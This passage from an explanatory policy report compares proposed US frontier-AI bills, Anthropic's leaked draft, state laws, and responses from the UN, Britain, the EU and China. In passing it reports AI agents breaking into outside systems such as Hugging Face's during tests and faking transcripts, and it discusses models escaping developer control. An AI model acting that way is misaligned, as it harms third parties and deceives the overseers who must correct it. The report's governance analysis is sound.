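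Punchbowl reported, according to the financial news service Newsquawk, that the three senators were close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. If so, Anthropic helped delay legislation while publicly asking for it, though it may have been holding out for a better bill.

### What would the three proposals do?

By 4 December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. That would have been surprising in June, when even the bill Bullock considered the best available centred on preempting state laws.

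Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. Independent organisations would evaluate models and the government could block one, but no binding federal standards would set in advance how safe a model has to be. Obernolte has not joined the new version, though Trahan says they are still talking.

**The MONITOR Act**, a bill from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require a developer to get officials' approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the evaluating. Under FRONTIER, by contrast, a release goes ahead unless officials stop it. Of the three bills, MONITOR is the closest to the licensing that Altman proposed in 2023 and later turned against.

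Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A law would at least be public, unlike the administration's framework. But approval before release would not by itself have covered the unreleased model behind most of the July attack.

Beyer, the California Democrat Sara Jacobs and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of the **SAFE AI Act** on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates their draft text to 2 December. It is still a discussion draft, and it is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest.

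The proposal would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that companies would face civil penalties for violations.

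The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would then probably not have to show that anyone at OpenAI meant to attack it. None of the company leaders has asked for a rule this strict, although Amodei wants to keep existing liability law.

SAFE is also the first bill to deal directly with pacing. CAISI, the federal testing body, could require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to AI development, which would presumably include computing power. It could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". This would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research, as Hashim and colleagues point out, whereas Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait would only postpone it.

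A limit on growth needs an agreed way to measure growth, though. METR's estimates for Anthropic varied so much with the method that a company accused of exceeding a limit could probably find a reasonable method that put its growth under the limit.

The draft's other weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If the bill became law on 1 February 2027, those measures would begin on 1 August 2028. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher several months before then, and the period in which Amodei fears an internet-wide botnet would be long over.

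### The bill Anthropic circulated privately

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. A spokesperson told Reuters that the bill set out the framework the company had released in June, including an ability "to block or deter dangerous deployments" (*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*, 2026).

The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency or official could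 suspend a model.

According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the bill made him "viscerally angry", noticed that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of *not* blocking the model.

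Critics also objected to how evaluators would be certified and paid. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but could certify themselves, and the companies they examined could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Bullock expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. A company could choose not to rehire a strict evaluator, so banning fees that depend on the result would not remove the pressure to be lenient.

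*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would also have overridden some state laws, but not those on child safety and civil rights. The draft gave the Commerce Department no authority to set later standards for evaluators or safe models, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. This is a strange design for a company that expects AI to change drastically within a year or two.

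Anthropic had a reason to want judges involved. In June the government had taken Anthropic's two best models offline after what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the company was more afraid of government rules against itself than of the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone.

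Court review can protect a company even if officials act first, as they could under Conner's proposal for temporary restrictions. Acting quickly matters most when a developer is about to publish a model's weights.

Hashim thinks the draft had better provisions than the July version of FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research. But he considers the draft much weaker overall, and thinks it might even have made a dangerous model harder to stop than under current law.

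Within days Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei asked in a November essay for the government to have direct power to block models, and for federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states could exceed. This is a large change in the company's public position, and the critics probably contributed to it. What Anthropic's lobbyists ask for when Congress starts negotiating over the text will show whether the company holds to that position.

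### How the four compare

The names in brackets show who asked for each measure. The information on the three congressional proposals comes from Hashim and colleagues, and the information on Anthropic's draft comes mainly from Hashim. A dash means they describe no such rule.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | None known |
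| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | Commerce Department, unable to set standards |
| Outside tests (Amodei, OpenAI) | Yes, by independent organisations | Yes, by independent organisations | Yes, by the government | Yes, by self-certified evaluators |
| Embedded evaluators, who could help verify a slowdown (Amodei, laboratory employees) | – | – | Yes | No, only periodic evaluations |
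| Power to block models (Amodei) | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes | Only through a court |
| Incident reports (Amodei, OpenAI) | Yes, in the July version | – | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on growth in capability (Amodei, Altman and Brockman) | No | No | Yes, if CAISI sets them | – |
| Liability for a model's unintended harm to outsiders | – | – | Yes | – |
| Stronger state laws survive (Amodei; OpenAI wants federal law to override them) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
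| Start | – | – | Emergency orders almost at once, most rules after 18 months | – |

### What do the state laws already require?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a safety framework and follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects whistleblowers, and developers can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

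New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has since enacted its own law, SB 315.

SB 53 and RAISE neither require models to pass a government test nor let officials block them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, attributes this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, after which state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability. Anthropic backed SB 53. The public broadcaster KQED reported that Amodei thought it could go further, but had worried that the precise tests in SB 1047 would soon be out of date.

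The events of 2026 exposed two gaps in these laws, one of which is how they define an incident. The state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. They also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody at Hugging Face, so OpenAI could probably argue that California's law, SB 53, did not require it to report the attack. The deception clause might have applied to the agents' faked transcripts, but in SB 53 it covers only deception that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

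The other gap in SB 53 is its computing threshold. Kaplan said that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations, so most of them apparently would not count as frontier models under the law. Anthropic publishes safety information about them anyway, but a rival using equally efficient methods could build very capable models without the law applying to them.

### Should federal law override them?

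The best argument for preemption is that a developer can't easily train a different model for each state, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. California's legislators would then be making policy for people in Texas who never voted for them. Filling out reporting forms for fifty states would also leave safety staff less time for safety work.

Its opponents reply that states have passed rules while Congress has not, so a weak federal law that overrode the state rules could leave the public worse off than no federal law. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, argues that if Congress overrides many state safety laws, it should at least create federal rules that can change over time. According to Bot Mutiny, Democrats have rejected some proposals because they feared weakening the laws in California, New York and Illinois.

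If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, as California does, a federal ceiling would cancel New York's 72-hour deadline. Under a federal floor, New York could keep its deadline, and a company would have to meet both. The Great American AI Act would have strengthened one protection while dropping another. FPF found that its definition of an incident, unlike the state laws', did not require actual harm, so it might have covered the Hugging Face attack better. But the act left out the clause on deceptive models. A floor would have kept that clause alongside the act's broader definition.

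PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic supports the AI safety rules in a Massachusetts economic development bill, while OpenAI and Google oppose them. Until Congress passes a law, opposing a state bill means opposing the only binding rules on offer, even if OpenAI can say that it wants one federal law instead of many state ones.

### What did the elections and the polls change?

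Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, according to Hashim and colleagues. The party will then decide which bills get hearings and votes, so Johnson will no longer be able to keep a bill off the House floor in deference to the White House. Cantwell, who found the Senate negotiators' draft too weak, is the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee and would normally become its chair.

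Every bill that has not passed by 3 January also expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it in the new Congress. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto any that pass. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. A bill's chances therefore depend more on Republicans such as Maloy and Obernolte than on the Democratic majority, unless Trump changes his mind.

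The AI industry's super PACs lost most of their biggest races, but it is hard to say how much AI affected the result. Polling is better evidence of what people want from AI policy. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll, conducted for their own publication *Transformer*, that found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

Public support for caution is not new, however. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of American adults wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, but Congress still passed no such rules. Voters can favour a slowdown and choose candidates for other reasons, so politicians have faced few consequences for ignoring the polls.

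Some in both parties now expect that to change. Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until the 2028 presidential election to deliver safeguards. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, has written that to win that election, his party needs to answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast. If more Republicans agree with Moran, a bill could get the votes it needs in the Senate, but it probably wouldn't include SAFE's limits on how fast AI may improve.

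## How have the United Nations, Britain, the European Union and China responded?

Amodei and Altman also took their case to foreign governments. On 23 September 2026, eleven days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, both addressed the United Nations Security Council, where the US rejected new international bodies to govern AI. Britain has since proposed an international agreement. The European Union already has an AI law and may soon use it against the two men's companies.

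### The Security Council meeting

France, which chaired the council that month, called the meeting. The council also heard from Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs a scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in 2025. The speakers included the heads of both the company whose agents carried out the July attack and the company they attacked.

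Amodei made the most specific requests. ABC News' *For the sake of humanity, please control the AI technology we created* (2026) reports that he asked world leaders to agree not to let AI build biological weapons and to work out how to verify what models can do. He also wanted common standards for testing and for dealing with misuse and loss of control.

Altman spoke more about who should make the decisions. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying the most important ones "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He reminded the council that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before.

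Shang and Tan (2026) reported for China's state news agency, in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, that Delangue and the other three speakers agreed that AI's rapid development creates risks and is hard to regulate. Delangue may still want different rules from Amodei, because Hugging Face's business depends on developers sharing models freely and could lose a lot from rules that restrict downloads.

The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, came closest to endorsing pacing. He said AI's capabilities must grow in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control them, and wanted countries to write the rules together at the UN. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right."

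The United States disagreed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or to "constrain it with new global governance structure". He offered to share the technology's benefits with allies instead. The US can veto any binding Security Council resolution, so the council can't impose rules on AI while the US holds this position. Most of the companies asking for rules are also American, so other governments have limited influence over what they build in the US.

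China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for international solidarity and for giving development and security equal weight. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) contrasts China's support for shared global governance with the American refusal. That contrast makes China's position sound closer to Amodei's than it was. Fu also warned countries against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" in technology and forcing others to take sides. He named nobody, but his objection applies to Amodei's June plan for cooperation among democracies.

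Russia's deputy ambassador also wanted people to keep control of AI, but thought each country should choose its own controls.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, returned to the subject at the council on 24 November. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he asked for common minimum standards for frontier models, shared methods of checking their risks, and eventually an international framework with independent oversight. He said AI companies should be as accountable as the makers of aircraft and medicines. He wants to pursue these goals through two existing bodies that cannot give companies orders: Bengio's panel, which gives all countries the same evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where every country can speak.

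Ryan, who criticised Amodei's reliance on democracies, had proposed a more ambitious route in June. He wanted the General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next big jump in AI's abilities. Countries with weak health systems or cyber defences would be central to setting the standards, because they are among the most exposed to AI-assisted attacks. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, so the US couldn't stop this process alone, but the assembly's resolutions on such matters don't bind governments. Ryan also wants an international body to be able to restrict the most dangerous systems, which is the sort of structure Kratsios rejected.

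### Britain's Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham began promoting a global AI agreement the day before the council met. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented Britain as an honest broker. In 2027, Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the US, China and the EU.

Burnham sounded more urgent on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that countries must agree on one principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems. He said self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months" (CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

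He was drawing on a letter that the UK AI Security Institute had sent him the day before and that he had asked it to publish. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the institute's directors as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They also saw no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on more capable systems. To show how much research AI already does, they cited OpenAI's own estimate that its research agents' work in September was worth about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. The institute has tested many frontier models and doesn't sell any, so its judgement about safety techniques carries more weight than a company's.

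Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office lists four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. AI serves the public, for example in science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

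Governments already know how to implement the second and third guardrails. They could require incident reports, as California does, and give outside evaluators a right of access. The first is much harder, because if the institute is right that nobody knows how to make a model reliably do what its developers intend, applying it strictly would rule out every frontier model on sale. The G20 would probably treat it as an aim unless someone could turn it into a test. The institute plans to publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and those details will matter more than the wording of the principle.

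None of the compact's four guardrails would slow AI down or let a government block a model, so they are much weaker than what Amodei is calling for. This makes the compact easier to sign, and Hassabis endorsed it the same day. Even the US might accept it, since six American companies have already made similar promises under the White House Accord and Kratsios objected to new structures rather than to principles. Miliband's hope for a single set of global standards will be harder to reconcile with Kratsios's position.

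Countries have signed documents like this before. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the US and China, agreed that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm, but their declaration was not binding. In February 2025 the US and Britain declined to sign a broader declaration at the Paris summit. Another declaration would therefore prove little unless governments also agreed on how to check compliance.

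### Why not pass a British law first?

A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September, but Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham wanted international principles to come first. His party, Labour, had promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models.

Britain has reasonable grounds to wait for an international agreement before passing its own law. Most of these companies are American, and a British law couldn't easily stop them from training a model in Texas. If Britain's rules differed from everyone else's, companies might delay releasing their models there. But Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could directly cover research at one of the world's leading laboratories. Passing a law first would also give Britain a working example to show the G20. If Britain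 waits and the negotiations fail or take years, it will have no law or agreement in the meantime.

For now, Burnham has concentrated on testing and defence. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and his government has budgeted another £500 million for frontier model testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. He has also offered the AI Security Institute's help to other countries and to AI companies that want independent tests, which are voluntary.

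In the week before Burnham's speech, attackers hit Britain's work and pensions ministry, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The government plans to pass a cyber security bill that would make essential services such as hospitals and power companies report serious attacks within 24 hours, and would extend the rules to data centres. These duties would mainly help potential victims protect themselves, and would do little to make an AI company warn a hospital that the company's agents had broken in, which is what Lehane asked Congress to require.

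### What can the European Union already enforce?

The EU is further ahead because it passed its AI Act in 2024. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, the same figure Anthropic later proposed to Congress. Developers must test these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The rules apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company trained it.

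These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in Europe, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The percentage matters most for large companies. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, its annual revenue would be about $27 billion and its maximum fine about $800 million. California's transparency law caps fines at $1 million per violation.

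The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in the autumn. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that they covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether companies run models in environments the models can't break out of. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world but didn't name any companies. Euronews identified OpenAI and Anthropic as two of the recipients and linked the requests to the summer's break-ins.

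On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission also wanted to know whether the companies' agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. Its spokesperson would confirm only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

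### Does the research exemption cover the incidents?

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents broke into outside systems during tests, so some lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish anyone for the break-ins.

Those lawyers seem to have a strong case about the unreleased research model behind most of the July attack. The exemption seems less likely to apply to the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, since that model was already public. It also doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but OpenAI and Anthropic thought they were running isolated simulations, and a court might not count an accidental attack on a real server as a real-world test.

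The Commission may try another argument. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The reasoning is presumably that a company selling advanced models in Europe has to consider the dangers of developing them as well as selling them.

If the lawyers are right, European law, much like Amodei's June plan, doesn't cover models that are still inside the company. Even if the Commission won the argument, it would be fining a company for poor precautions after an attack, which is a much weaker power than being able to stop a training run.

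### How have OpenAI and Anthropic responded to the Commission?

Two of the companies most vocal in asking for regulation may therefore be the first to face enforcement under the AI Act. Both voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged these insufficient, so it sent formal requests, to which both have replied. Neither immediately answered Bloomberg's questions about the planned investigations.

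In 2025, both also signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out ways to comply with the Act. Meta refused to sign it.

A formal investigation would help show what the companies mean by regulation. Amodei wants the law to cover models in training and internal use, so it would be awkward for Anthropic to argue that European law doesn't apply to its internal tests. It wouldn't be inconsistent, though, because a company can want a stricter law and still defend itself under the current one. But if Anthropic or OpenAI relied on the exemption and then opposed closing it, their calls for regulation would be hard to take seriously.

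The cases could also discourage companies from reporting incidents. The Commission knows about these break-ins largely because the companies disclosed them. If only companies that admit to incidents are investigated, the next company will have a reason to say nothing. Regulators can reduce that problem by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself, and by questioning companies that haven't disclosed anything, as Virkkunen's wider round of requests may do.

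### China: human control and open models

China's leaders responded to the September calls mainly with general principles. President Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit on the day of the Security Council meeting. During the visit, he said that AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Two months later, Burnham centred his proposal on the same principle. Xi was more cautious than Trump, who had just called the danger a hoax, but he didn't commit Chinese companies to anything.

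At the UN, Fu urged countries to promote open-source models, which anyone can download, and accused unnamed powers of seeking "digital hegemony". A country that relies on an American company's servers can lose access suddenly, as Anthropic's foreign customers did in June when the US government ordered the company to cut them off. A hospital running a downloaded Chinese model could have kept using it. China also has a commercial interest in wider adoption of open-source models, because its developers make the best ones.

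Open models are hard to reconcile with human control, though, because a Chinese company could not recall a published model that turned out to be dangerous. This also makes it hard to keep AI away from bad actors, which is Burnham's fourth guardrail and could become one of the harder points to negotiate with China.

China may be preparing stricter rules at home. Its economic planning agency said on 3 November that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. Under rules in force since 2023, companies that offer generative AI services to the Chinese public must, among other things, carry out security assessments and register their algorithms. Much of this concerns what a chatbot may say. The rules exempt research on systems that the public can't use, much as the EU's law does. Standards for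 the whole life cycle might also cover that research, depending on how officials write them.

The clearest sign of concern was an essay published that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion (very fast recursive self-improvement) could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

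The essay weakens one claim in the American debate, that Beijing would never take such risks seriously enough to negotiate over them. But it isn't policy, and Chinese laboratories haven't slowed down because of it.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most practical result of Xi's visit was an agreement to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House and the Chinese government published nearly identical descriptions of it, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The two governments also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The next round is due in November.

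The summit produced no formal AI agreement beyond this, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants a channel through which each country can quickly alert the other if one of its own models causes serious trouble. But in mid-November EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

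Such a channel could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack. If agents escaped from a Chinese laboratory and began breaking into American power companies, US officials might assume that China's military was responsible and retaliate. Chinese officials could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and help the victims shut the agents out. The Americans would still need a way to check the story, since a government that had ordered an attack could also claim it was an accident.

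The channel, which reports often compare to the nuclear hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, will work much better if both countries first require AI companies to report incidents quickly. A government knows when it has launched a missile, but it may not know about an AI incident, and it can't warn another government until it does. Even OpenAI did not at first know that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. The US has no federal law that requires AI companies to report incidents quickly.

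### How the four responses compare

Of the four, only the EU could soon penalise OpenAI or Anthropic for how they develop AI, and its power to act on the summer's incidents is disputed.

| | What binds companies now | What officials have promised or planned | What they have only said |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Nothing | Work through the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Guterres wants an international framework with independent oversight |
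| Britain | No law specific to frontier models; testing by the AI Security Institute is voluntary | Draft international standards, a Manchester Compact in 2027 and a cyber security bill | Humans must always control AI |
| European Union | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and security for the most capable models, with fines of up to 3% of revenue | Reported investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which the Commission has not confirmed | AI must remain under human direction |
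| China | Duties for public AI services, such as security assessments and registration | Faster legislation, safety standards for the whole life cycle, and an incident channel and talks with the US | AI must develop under human control; other countries should promote open models |
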